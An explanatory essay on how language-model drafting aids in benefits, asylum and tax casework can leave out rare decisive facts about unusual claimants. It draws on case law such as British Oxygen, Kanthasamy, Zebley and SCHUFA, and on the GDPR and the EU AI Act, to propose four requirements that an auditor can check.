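# Language model drafting aids and the individual assessment of unusual claimants in benefits, immigration and tax casework

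## How casework is decided and where language models help

Casework is the part of public administration in which an official takes one person's claim, establishes the facts, applies the rules and gives a decision with reasons. Benefits, immigration and tax offices all do it in large volumes. Agencies in the United States decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, as Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, their account of a trial with Colorado's unemployment insurance office.

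Since 2024, several agencies have tested or adopted language models (programs that produce text in response to text) to help with this work. A drafting aid is a language model tool that produces text for a caseworker, such as a file summary or a draft decision. Some caseworkers are officials with the power to decide a claim, such as Colorado's adjudicators, the UK's asylum decision-makers and Nevada's appeal referees. Others are advisers, who help or recommend and leave the decision to someone else.

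### One claim, from application to appeal

In an invented unemployment scheme, the agency normally refuses people who resign, but people forced to resign by danger at work qualify. Ms R resigned because of a real danger at work, which she mentions once, near the end of a long interview. The correct decision is to pay her.

A claim in Colorado starts with an application in which the claimant explains how and why the job ended. The adjudicator checks whether she earned enough in the relevant period and lost the work through no fault of her own. The agency also notifies the employer, who can dispute the claim. An undisputed layoff may need no further inquiry. If the two accounts differ, the adjudicator sends questions to one side or both, and the exchange can take weeks. Ms R and her employer both report a resignation, so nothing on the forms marks her claim as worth a closer look.

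The evidence then depends on what the caseworker asks and notices. Magesh and colleagues give a real parallel to Ms R, in which a claimant may "offhandedly" mention worries about staffing and safety as reasons for quitting, and the adjudicator has to find out whether those worries meet the legal test. In asylum work, a similar remark can appear deep in an interview transcript. These transcripts run to 50 pages or more, according to *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which covers two tools that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, piloted in 2024.

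Caseworkers next look up the relevant policy. Colorado's labor and employment code is nearly 400,000 words long, and asylum decision-makers search official notes on conditions in each country, which is slow, especially for new staff. Ms R's caseworker needs the exception for danger at work, but will look for it only after noticing the danger.

The caseworker then decides and writes reasons. In US unemployment insurance, federal and state teams review a random sample of these decisions every quarter to check that the adjudicator applied the law correctly and reasoned adequately. A refusal of Ms R's claim could read well, stating that she resigned, that she gave no qualifying reason and that the rule therefore excludes her. A reviewer would have to go back to the interview to find the fault.

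Either side can appeal. In Nevada, a referee hears evidence and testimony from the parties and issues a written decision within 30 days, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. An appeal could overturn Ms R's refusal, but she might instead conclude from the refusal letter that the scheme has nothing for people who resign, and not appeal.

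Officials make many mistakes in this process without language models. Magesh and colleagues cite estimated error rates of 20 to 40 percent in the federal workers' compensation system, and a figure of 44 percent for incorrect denials of food stamps. The food stamp figure comes from a federal count that includes procedural errors as well as case errors, so some of those denials may still have been the right outcome. Even so, a drafting aid should be compared with a tired official who has a backlog and may also miss a sentence deep in a long file.

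### How a language model produces text

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents some of the token's meaning, and adds a code for the token's position. Layers of arithmetic then combine these lists, so that the numbers for each token depend on the tokens around it. From the result, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. The software picks a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the text is complete.

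*AI Insights*, the UK government's guidance on generative AI, sums this up as predicting "the likeliest outputs for given inputs". In casework, the probabilities depend on the agency's standing instructions to the model, the caseworker's request and whatever documents the tool supplies. A capable model can write a summary or a decision that depends on Ms R's sentence about danger if the input includes it, but no model can do so if the tool supplies only her application form. Commonly, the sentence is present among thousands of others and may or may not affect the text the model produces.

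A model's training stops at some date and may never have included an agency's internal guidance. Retrieval deals with this by adding documents to the input, without changing the model. The companion guidance, *AI Insights* on retrieval systems, describes the usual method. The agency's software cuts its policy documents into short passages, converts each into a list of numbers called an embedding, and stores the results. When a caseworker types a question, the software converts it in the same way and finds the passages with the closest embeddings. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, q·d / (|q||d|), where q is the question's embedding and d is a passage's. The software then gives the model the question and the best matches, and the model writes an answer.

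The search therefore limits the quality of the answer. Irrelevant passages lead to wrong answers, and incomplete or contradictory ones can lead the model to fill gaps with invented detail. In Ms R's case, much depends on how the question is worded. "Can someone who resigned claim?" will match the general rule on resignation most closely, while a question that mentions danger is much more likely to retrieve the exception.

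### Four kinds of drafting aid

Drafting aids differ in where they enter a claim, and so in how they can fail someone like Ms R.

| Kind | Material in | Text out | Possible failure for Ms R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Interview transcript, notes, letters | A short account of the file | The account leaves out the danger |
| Policy search | A question, plus retrieved passages | An answer drawn from policy | The answer gives the general rule without the exception |
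| Suggested questions | The application and the employer's reply | Topics or questions to put to the parties | No question asks why she left |
| Draft decision | The file and the relevant law | A proposed outcome with reasons | A fluent refusal |

The Home Office runs a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation, which condenses interview transcripts and became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Alex Norris (2026). All asylum decision-makers have also had its policy search tool, Asylum Policy Search, since July 2025, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group. The prototype from the Colorado trial lists topics worth following up and then drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit. Nevada's employment agency has bought a tool for unemployment appeals that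 drafts a ruling from the hearing record for a referee to approve.

The boundaries between these kinds of tool are less firm than a table suggests. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for an industry award, describes the appeals tool's output as summaries and "recommendations", whereas The Nevada Independent describes a ruling that needs the referee's sign-off. A text that contains an outcome and the reasons for it is a draft decision, whatever it is called. Policy search also overlaps with drafting. An ordinary search engine returns the original passage, but the Open Rights Group points out that both Home Office tools, including the one for policy search, write new text and can therefore reframe or leave out relevant facts.

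A model's text contains an omission when it leaves out a decisive fact that is in the file. An omission from a summary does no harm if the caseworker also reads the whole transcript, and Norris told Parliament that asylum decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding. Suggested questions carry a different risk, because if nobody asks Ms R why she left, the fact may never enter the file, and the caseworker will not find it even by reading every page.

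### The usual case, the unusual claimant and the decisive fact

The usual case is the most common pattern of facts and outcome for a type of claim. Statisticians call it the modal case. For resignations in the invented scheme, the usual case is that the person left for ordinary reasons and the agency correctly refuses their claim.

A fact in the file is decisive if removing it, and changing nothing else, would change the correct outcome. Ms R qualifies, but if the danger were removed from her file, the correct outcome would be refusal. The same sentence would make no difference in the file of someone who had been laid off, since she would qualify anyway. Whether a fact is decisive therefore depends on the rules and the rest of the file, so it can't be determined from a list of important words.

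An unusual claimant is a person whose correct outcome depends on facts, or a combination of facts, that are rare among claims of that type. A combination can be rare even when each fact in it is common. For example, many people resign and many complain about safety at work, but far fewer resign over safety concerns.

The phrase "of that type" matters because whether a claimant is unusual depends on how claims are categorised. If the agency had a separate category for resignations over safety, Ms R would be an ordinary member of it. Anyone who tests a drafting aid has to fix the type of claim before counting who is unusual. Otherwise, a supplier could remove the unusual claimants from the count by redrawing the categories.

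### Unusual, difficult and protected

Ms R's claim is unusual but easy to decide, because one rule settles it once the caseworker has seen and accepted the sentence about danger. Common claims can be difficult, as when an employer says it dismissed someone for misconduct, the worker denies it, and the caseworker has to choose between two plausible accounts. An agency that reserves careful human reading for difficult claims, and identifies them by length or by disagreement between the parties, may well send Ms R's claim down the fast route.

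Being an unusual claimant is also different from belonging to a protected group. Discrimination law protects people on the basis of characteristics such as race, sex or disability, and the usual statistical test compares outcomes between groups. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, distinguish this from their own question, which is whether a rule suits the particular person, whatever the figures for that person's group. For example, suppose 500 men and 500 women resign, and ten of each left because of danger. If caseworkers using a drafting aid wrongly refuse all 20, a comparison of men with women shows no difference, even though all 20 were entitled to the benefit.

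All three can occur in one case. A deaf worker might leave a factory because its alarms make a sound but have no lights. Few people resign for this reason, it arises from a disability, and the caseworker must make a hard judgment about how dangerous the factory was for her. A group comparison might detect the problem if the agency refused enough deaf claimants, but it would need far more of them than most offices see in a year.

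Cen and Raghavan list four ways in which a person can become an exception to a rule derived from data: the training data may include few similar people, the model may be too simple to capture the real pattern, the population the agency now serves may differ from the one that supplied the data, or the rule may be unable to take in relevant information. Their argument concerns scoring tools, such as those that rate loan applicants, and needs some adjustment here. Most scoring tools accept only a fixed list of inputs, whereas a language model accepts a sentence about anything. But if the model's summary leaves out the danger, that information is lost at the next step, and the caseworker who relies on the summary cannot tell Ms R from any other person who resigned.

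### The question

A drafting aid can raise average accuracy and still make decisions worse for people like Ms R. Suppose, with invented figures, that 980 of 1,000 resignation claims are usual and 20 are like hers. We can compare the decisions caseworkers make without the aid (unaided) and with it (aided).

| | Usual claims correct | Claims like Ms R's correct | All claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
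| Unaided decisions | 882 of 980 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 896 (89.6%) |
| Aided decisions | 931 of 980 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 939 (93.9%) |

Overall accuracy rises by more than four points while wrong refusals of people like Ms R double, from six to twelve. In general, overall accuracy is (1 − r)u + rv, where r is the share of unusual claimants, u is the accuracy on usual claims and v is the accuracy on unusual ones. If 2 percent of claimants are unusual, a one-point gain in u cancels a 49-point loss in v. A single target for overall accuracy, such as the 90 percent success rate in Nevada's contract with Google, would not by itself reveal such a loss.

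Greater consistency, which Nevada's agency lists among its tool's benefits, does not ensure individual assessment either. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, distinguishes individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, from both consistency and non-discrimination. An agency that refused everyone who resigned would be consistent, but it would decide Ms R's case wrongly.

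Anyone approving, testing or challenging a drafting aid therefore needs to know whether aided decisions are right as often as unaided ones on claims whose correct outcome depends on a rare decisive fact, and in which direction the wrong decisions err. Direction matters because a tool that only added noise would lead caseworkers to pay some people they should refuse and refuse some they should pay, whereas a tool that pulled decisions toward the usual case would lead them to give unusual claimants the usual outcome more often than they made the reverse mistake. The comparison could also favour the tool. If a summary picked out Ms R's one sentence about danger and put it where a hurried caseworker would see it, her claim would be less likely to be wrongly decided than before.

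## What individual assessment the law requires

Individual assessment is the duty to decide a claim on the claimant's own facts and to remain open to departing from a general policy. Courts and legislatures developed it gradually, under names such as due process, reasonableness and the rule against fettering discretion, and most of it predates drafting aids. Rules on automated decisions and human review supplement this duty.

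An official has to establish the claimant's own facts in every claim, but has to be open to departing from a policy only where legislation gives the official some discretion to do so.

### Fixed rules and room for judgment

Most areas of casework include some questions that a fixed rule settles, some that require an evaluation and some that leave the agency a choice.

| Area | A fixed rule settles | An official must evaluate | The agency has a choice |
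|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit | The minimum earnings | Whether the person had a good enough reason to leave | Whether to waive recovery of an overpayment |
| Immigration | The minimum salary for a work visa | Whether a fear of persecution is well founded | Whether compassion justifies an exemption |
| Tax | The date when a return is due | Whether a late filer had a reasonable excuse | Whether special circumstances justify a smaller penalty |

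An adjudicator who finds that a worker earned too little cannot pay her out of sympathy, and a drafting aid can properly state the minimum bluntly. The agency must still count the worker's earnings correctly, including, for example, wages from a kind of second job that few claimants have. Tests such as "well founded" or "reasonable" require more individual assessment, because nobody can list all the facts that satisfy them. Where a statute gives an agency a choice, the agency normally writes a policy so that its officials choose consistently, and most litigation about rigid decisions concerns such policies.

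Ms R's claim depends mainly on rules, so she does not need leniency. The adjudicator uses judgment in deciding whether the danger was real. If the adjudicator overlooks the danger altogether, the refusal is wrong, and she is in a stronger legal position than someone who asks an agency to make an exception to its policy.

### Policies and relevant facts in Britain

The leading British case on rigid policies is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). A 1966 Act allowed, but did not require, the Board of Trade to make grants towards new industrial plant, and the Board decided not to pay for any item that cost less than £25. The British Oxygen Company, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, argued that the Board could not bind itself with such a rule. The House of Lords disagreed. It held that an authority that has dealt with a multitude of similar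 applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided that it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The authority need not hold an oral hearing, and it was sufficient that officials had carefully considered what the company had to say.

An authority that refuses to listen at all has fettered its discretion, meaning that it has given up a choice that Parliament told it to make. One of the judges, Viscount Dilhorne, thought it "somewhat pointless and a waste of time" to consider applications that were bound to fail under the policy. That was reasonable for a £25 threshold, since a company can hardly say anything new about the price of a cylinder. People's reasons for leaving a job or fleeing a country are much harder to foresee, so a policy on them is more likely to be applied to a case that its drafters did not anticipate.

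The rule against fettering discretion does not fit drafting aids neatly. An official may be willing to listen and still never learn that the claimant said something new, because the summary left it out. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the Open Rights Group commissioned from three barristers, found no fettering in the way asylum officials appeared to be using the Home Office's tools. The barristers reasoned that the officials still exercised their own judgment, but added that practice might change.

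The barristers were more worried about the duty to weigh relevant facts. British courts require asylum decision-makers to take everything material into account and to show in their reasoning that they have properly considered every factor that might help the applicant. According to the Open Rights Group opinion, the human decision-maker must take each relevant fact into account, even if the software has already done so. An official who relies on a summary that omits a relevant fact may therefore breach the duty. Reading the whole transcript, as the Home Office requires, would solve the problem, but the barristers saw no adequate technical measures or audits to ensure that officials did so.

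The Tameside duty, named after a 1976 British case about schools, also helps anyone who has to approve or challenge a tool. It requires an authority to take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs for a decision. The barristers apply it to the choice of software as well as to each claim. They think the Home Office risks acting unlawfully unless it measures how often its tools produce inaccurate text and whether asylum decisions get worse as a result. They wrote for a campaign group and expected the courts to rule on several of these questions later.

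The other doctrine allows a court to set aside a decision that rests on a mistake of fact. The Court of Appeal gave the usual conditions in E v Secretary of State for the Home Department (2004). The mistake must concern an existing fact, which can include the availability of evidence, and the true position must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable. The claimant and her advisers must not have caused the mistake, and it must have played a material part in the reasoning. Under British law, a letter telling Ms R that she gave no qualifying reason for leaving would be a good candidate for challenge under this doctrine, because anyone could find the reason in the interview.

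### Guidelines and reasons in Canada

An official can know every relevant fact about a person and still fail to assess that person individually. Jeyakannan Kanthasamy, a Tamil from northern Sri Lanka, was 16 when his family sent him to an uncle in Canada, after the Sri Lankan army and police had detained and questioned him. Canada refused him refugee protection. He then asked for permission to apply for permanent residence from within Canada, under a statutory power to grant exemptions for humanitarian and compassionate reasons. Under ministerial guidelines, officers were to look for hardship that was "unusual and undeserved or disproportionate", a phrase that does not appear in the statutory provision.

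The officer accepted a psychologist's diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder but discounted it because Kanthasamy had not shown that he was in treatment or that he could not get treatment in Sri Lanka. She did not weigh the psychologist's conclusion that removal would make his condition worse. She likewise tested his youth and the discrimination he faced separately against the guidelines' wording, and dropped each factor when it fell short.

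In *Kanthasamy v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada set the refusal aside by five votes to two. The majority held that the officer had treated three helpful adjectives as legal thresholds and had never considered the young man's circumstances as a whole, and so had fettered her discretion. The two dissenters agreed that officers must not apply the guidelines as a strict test to the exclusion of everything else, but they did not think this officer had done so. They also feared that a looser test would turn an exceptional remedy into a separate immigration route.

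The majority faulted the structure of the reasoning, and a draft decision can repeat that fault without omitting any facts. If the tool gives each factor in the guidelines its own heading and conclusion, the draft may include every decisive fact, yet nobody may have considered those facts together. A claimant whose case rests on a rare combination of ordinary facts has the most to lose from this layout.

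The Supreme Court of Canada later explained, in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), what the written reasons must do. Alexander Vavilov's parents were Russian spies who were living in Canada under false names when he was born in 1994. He did not know they were spies and grew up believing he was Canadian. In 2014 the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for the children of a foreign government's diplomats, representatives or employees. The court held that the Registrar could not reasonably apply the exception to children whose parents had no diplomatic privileges or immunities.

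The judgment also gives general guidance on reasons. A decision is unreasonable if the official fundamentally misunderstood the evidence or failed to take account of it. The reasons must deal meaningfully with the person's central concerns but need not answer every argument, since that would paralyse the agency. If a decision threatens someone's life, liberty, dignity or livelihood, the official must explain why the decision best reflects what the legislature intended. Agencies may use checklists and templates to keep decisions consistent, as long as these do not fetter officials' discretion. The law firm Torys reported in *Don't Just Do It—justify It!* (2025) that the court had since confirmed that justification is central.

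### Hearings and lists in the United States

In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process protects a claimant's chance to speak. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), New York City residents challenged officials who stopped their welfare payments before offering a full hearing. The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first. Recipients were entitled to be notified of the reasons, present their case in person and question adverse witnesses. An impartial official then had to base the decision on the evidence from the hearing and state the reasons for it.

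The city had allowed recipients to object in writing, but the Court thought this unrealistic for many people with little education. It also refused to let the caseworker present the recipient's side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against the recipient. A model's summary is also a second-hand account, and although the model has no stake in the case, the claimant has just as little control over what the summary leaves out.

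The right has limits. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, after weighing the recipient's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of extra safeguards and the cost to the public. Both cases concerned people who were already receiving a benefit. For new unemployment claims, a federal statute requires states to offer a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal to anyone whose claim they deny. If Ms R's claim arose in an American state, she could therefore ask for a hearing, but she would first have to realise that she had something relevant to tell the tribunal.

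Sullivan v. Zebley concerns people whose conditions are rare. Brian Zebley was a child with congenital brain damage, developmental delay and problems with his eyes, muscles and bones. The federal government refused him disability benefits because his condition neither matched nor equalled any entry on an official list of impairments. For children, the inquiry ended there. Adults who failed to match the list went on to a further stage, at which officials asked whether that particular person could work, and about 25 percent of adult claimants qualified at that stage.

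The government had described the children's list as covering the "more common impairments". Down's syndrome, muscular dystrophy and autism had no entries of their own. A child could also be refused benefits because he had an unusual combination of impairments. If his growth was slightly less impaired than one entry required and his IQ was just above the limit in another, he did not qualify, however badly the two conditions together affected him.

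In *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the government could not decide children's disability claims solely from a fixed list of impairments. Congress had promised benefits to children whose impairments were of "comparable severity" to those that would disable an adult. The Court held that no fixed list could cover all of these children, because conditions and their effects on different children vary endlessly. The government argued that it had no practical alternative, since children do not work. The Court replied that officials could ask how well a child walks, dresses, eats, plays and copes at school.

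Zebley's victory was partly temporary. To comply with the judgment, the Social Security Administration's rule *Supplemental Security Income; Determining Disability for a Child Under Age 18* introduced an individual assessment of what each child could do. In 1996 Congress removed the "comparable severity" standard and required more serious limitations, as the Social Security Administration explained in a later rule, *Supplemental security income*. Zebley had won on the wording of a statute, which a legislature can change, so anyone citing the case against a drafting aid would first need to check what the current statute for that benefit requires.

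### Asylum claims in the European Union

Two European Union regulations adopted in 2024 expressly require individual assessment. Regulation 2024/1347 defines who qualifies for international protection, and Regulation 2024/1348 sets the procedure. National authorities must examine each application individually, objectively and impartially. They must consider the applicant's statements and documents, up-to-date information about the country of origin, and personal circumstances such as background, age and gender. Both regulations had begun to apply by 1 July 2026. The procedure regulation covers applications lodged from 12 June 2026, so authorities still handle older applications under the directive it replaced.

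The same legislation explicitly uses averages. Authorities must generally fast-track applicants whose nationality has a Union-wide protection rate of 20 percent or lower, unless conditions in the country have changed significantly or the applicant belongs to a group for which that rate is unrepresentative. The rate affects the speed of the procedure, but the authority must still examine the individual claim. If an office refused every applicant from a nationality with a low rate, most of its decisions would be correct, but it would refuse everyone in that group who had a valid claim.

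### Excuses in tax law

Tax offices apply many fixed rules, but penalties often depend on personal circumstances. A British taxpayer who files late can avoid the penalty by showing a "reasonable excuse". In Perrin v HMRC (2018), Christine Perrin appealed against late-filing penalties, arguing that she had believed her online return had gone through. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, dismissed her appeal but set out the steps a tribunal should follow when assessing such an excuse.

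To decide whether a taxpayer has a reasonable excuse, the tribunal first identifies the facts she relies on, including what she believed, and decides which of them she has proved. It then decides whether those facts amount to an objectively reasonable excuse for this taxpayer, given her experience, other relevant attributes and situation at the time. If they do, the tribunal determines when the excuse ended and whether she put matters right without unreasonable delay after that. Even ignorance of the law can sometimes qualify. Parliament has settled some of these questions in legislation. A shortage of money, for instance, does not count unless it resulted from events outside the taxpayer's control.

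A drafting aid that only compared her explanation with common excuses, such as illness or bereavement, would not assess what was reasonable for her. It could lead a caseworker to accept a familiar excuse that is weak on the facts or reject an unusual one that is good.

The American equivalent is "reasonable cause". For penalties on inaccurate returns, Treasury regulations call for a case-by-case decision based on all the pertinent facts, including the taxpayer's experience, knowledge and education. The most important fact is usually how much effort the taxpayer made to work out the correct tax. The IRS might therefore penalize an accountant for a mistake that it would excuse in someone new to the tax system.

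### The case for general rules

Individual judgment can also produce unfair decisions. Before 1978, American officials relied on vocational experts to say whether a disability claimant could find other work, and critics complained that these experts treated similar people differently. The government replaced much of their testimony with a published table. Officials matched the claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience against the table, which showed whether enough suitable jobs existed in the national economy.

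Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old hotel maid with a back condition, lost her claim under this table. An appeal court ruled in her favour because the government had not named specific jobs that she could do, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1983 in *Heckler v. Campbell*. The Court held that the government had to assess Campbell's own abilities on evidence from a hearing, but could settle the number of jobs in the economy through a single rulemaking because that number was the same for every claimant. A rule would be as fair as arguing the question in each case and more consistent, and it would avoid burdening an agency that had received about 2.3 million disability claims in a year.

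The Court noted an important safeguard in the regulations, which allowed officials to apply the table only when it described the claimant accurately and allowed claimants to offer evidence that it did not fit them. *Zebley* is consistent with this, since the adult system combined general rules with an alternative for people they did not describe, while the children's system had only the rules.

Justice Brennan agreed with the result in Campbell's case but criticised her hearing. She had no lawyer, little education and limited English. The judge had to decide whether she could regularly lift ten pounds, but never asked her about lifting, even though she said several times that she could not lift things. The government later found her disabled from January 1981, partly because of severe emotional problems that the first judge had not explored. The table may have been accurate about jobs, but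 it was applied to an incomplete description of Campbell. A drafting aid that suggested the missing questions could have helped her more than abolishing the table.

Clear rules have value in tax as well. In United States v. Boyle (1985), an executor had left an estate tax return to his lawyer, who filed it three months late because of a clerical error. The Supreme Court held that relying on a lawyer to meet a known deadline was not reasonable cause, and said it wanted as bright a line as possible. Four justices added that a person unable to meet the deadline because of illness or incapacity might be a different case.

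Consistency is a legal value in its own right. In *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada said that people are entitled to expect that officials will generally treat like cases alike and that outcomes will not depend on who decides. The court also recalled an earlier case in which an immigration official had relied on irrelevant stereotypes. A firm policy can protect an unusual claimant from such an official. But treating like cases alike does not require refusing Ms R, because her case differs from other resignations in the one respect that matters to the rule.

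These arguments support a drafting aid that finds the agency's published rules and states them accurately, but give much less support to a model's own tendency to favour the usual case. The Supreme Court accepted the jobs table because the government had made it through public rulemaking, where people could test its accuracy. The public has had no such chance to test a model's statistical tendencies. An agency that wants to rely on a general pattern can adopt it as a policy, publish it and defend it.

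### Four requirements that an auditor can check

No court has adopted a single test for drafting aids, but the law described above supports four requirements that an auditor can check against a sample of files. The decision-maker must receive the decisive facts and must be able to depart from policy. The reasons must address the claimant's case, and the claimant must be able to correct the record. How far each requirement binds an agency depends on the local statute.

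To check whether decisive facts reach the official who decides, an auditor first reads the whole file and marks those facts, then finds out what the official read before deciding. In Ms R's case, the summary must include the sentence about danger, or there must be good evidence that the adjudicator read the interview itself. A link to an unopened transcript is not enough. If an adviser prepares the file for someone else, what the adviser passes on must also include the sentence. The auditor should also review the questions the claimant was asked, because checking the summary cannot reveal a fact that nobody asked about.

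Almost every agency formally allows officials to depart from policy, so the auditor has to look at what happens in practice. Suppose the agency's guidance gives faulty machinery as its only example of danger, and Ms R left her job because a customer had repeatedly threatened to kill her. The legal test is danger at work, so an official who refuses her because she mentioned no machine has made the mistake that the majority found in *Kanthasamy*. The auditor can check whether the tool gave the official the legal test or only the example, and whether the official could change the proposed outcome without a supervisor's permission or hours of extra work. If officials have accepted all of the tool's proposed refusals, the auditor should find out whether any of those claimants had a case for departing from policy. The requirement of individual assessment does not allow anyone to waive a fixed rule,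 such as the minimum earnings.

To check the reasons, the auditor can cover the claimant's name and ask whether the agency could have sent the same letter to anyone else who resigned. The refusal telling Ms R that she had "no qualifying reason" fails this check. A better letter would say that she had reported a danger, and would either accept that as a qualifying reason or explain why it did not meet the test. She might have trouble challenging the reasons in a court that required answers only to central arguments, because she mentioned the danger once and in passing. Her stronger complaint would then be that the official overlooked relevant evidence. An agency that wants to decide correctly would address the danger without waiting for her to press the point.

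A claimant can correct the record only if she sees the account the official relies on, in a form she can understand and in time to change the result. European asylum law generally gives applicants a chance to comment on mistakes in the report or transcript of their interview. It is less settled whether they are entitled to see a model's summary. The Home Office said that it would not tell applicants about its summary tool, which it called an additional aid. In the Open Rights Group opinion, barristers argue that fairness entitles applicants to know about the tool and see its output, since they are well placed to spot errors about their own lives.

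If the agency wrote to Ms R before deciding and included the line "Our record shows that you gave no safety reason for leaving", she could reply the same day. If it told her only that people who resign do not qualify, she would have no way of knowing that her sentence about safety was missing from the record.

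## What the law asks of the official who signs a machine-made draft

Suppose Ms R's agency buys a drafting aid that proposes outcomes. The tool drafts a refusal, and an adjudicator reads it, finds it sensible and signs it two minutes later. The duty of individual assessment applies to this refusal as it would to any other. Under data protection law, it also matters whether a person took the decision at all. If nobody did, Ms R has extra rights, and the agency may have broken the law by automating the decision.

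### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers public agencies as well as companies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of benefits or asylum has legal effects. The exceptions are explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. A public agency will normally need to rely on the last.

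Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It would offer little protection if any human click were enough to avoid it, so guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 do not count token gestures as human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An adjudicator who approves Ms R's refusal after reading only the draft does not meet that standard, although the guidelines do not bind courts.

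The leading judgment concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the result to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain and delete the data behind it. SCHUFA gave only a general account of its method and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was concerned that applicants would otherwise lack protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to do so.

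How far this reasoning extends to drafting aids is debatable. SCHUFA's score was a prediction about a person that one company passed to another, whereas a drafting aid produces text, usually for officials in the same agency. Still, a proposed refusal that officials almost always sign is quite similar to a score that lenders almost always follow. A summary is a harder case because it proposes no outcome. But if the adjudicator reads nothing else, an omission from the summary can decide Ms R's claim as firmly as a low score decides a loan application. A high approval rate would not by itself prove that the drafting aid is effectively making the decisions, because officials should approve good drafts.

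The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act leaves most of the phrase's meaning to the courts and to any regulations that ministers make. SCHUFA does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

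The new rules are looser in that an agency may generally automate a significant decision if it tells the person about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. To automate one of these without the person's explicit consent, a public agency will usually need both legal authority and a substantial public interest. Asylum interviews and many disability claims are full of sensitive data, so agencies that handle them have good reason to keep evidence that their officials were meaningfully involved. If Ms R's file contains no such data, a British agency could automate her refusal but would owe her the safeguards above.

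### High-risk tools under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates tools according to their intended use, so an official's signature matters less. Its list of high-risk uses covers evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits. It also covers assisting authorities with applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, including judging the reliability of evidence. Because the list says "assisting", an asylum tool can be high-risk even if an official makes every decision. The list has no equivalent entry for tax casework, so a tool for assessing late-filing excuses may not be subject to duties that apply to a similar tool for benefits.

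An exception covers tools that do not pose a significant risk, for instance because they perform only a preparatory task and do not materially influence the outcome. It does not apply to tools that profile people. The exception would be hard to justify for a tool whose summaries officials read instead of the interviews, because leaving out Ms R's danger would change the result. The supplier might well claim it anyway, since summarising a file sounds preparatory. The supplier must document its assessment before putting the tool on the market, and an agency buying the tool should ask to see that assessment.

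Suppliers must design high-risk tools so that the people overseeing them can understand the tools' limits, guard against trusting them too readily and override them. The agency must assign this oversight to trained people with the necessary authority, and tell claimants that it is using the tool. Someone harmed by a decision based on the tool's output can ask for a clear explanation of the tool's role.

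Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026, and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for the listed uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Anyone relying on one of these duties would therefore need to check its date in the current consolidated text.

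### Officers and software in Canada

Canadian courts have tested the argument about human decisions most directly, in cases about a simpler tool. Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, applied for a work permit to run a business in Canada. An immigration officer refused the application because he was not satisfied that Haghshenas would leave at the end of his stay. Haghshenas argued that the refusal was unfair because the officer had used Chinook, software that helps officers review files and prepare reasons. He also argued that no decision made with Chinook could be reasonable until the government explained how machine learning had replaced human input, according to *Aye-Aye to AI* (2023), an account of the case by the law firm Fasken.

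In Haghshenas v. Canada (2023), a leading Canadian authority on AI assistance, the Federal Court upheld a visa officer's refusal. Justice Brown accepted that the decision had "input assembled by artificial intelligence", but found that the officer had made it. He said the court had to decide whether the process was fair and the decision reasonable, and that setting the decision aside merely because AI had helped would "elevate process over substance". BC Injury Law's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions* quotes these passages, but its title goes further than the ruling, because the judge was not asked to approve a decision written by a language model. The software in the case was Chinook, which Canada's immigration department describes as a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays file information more conveniently and contains no AI for decision-making.

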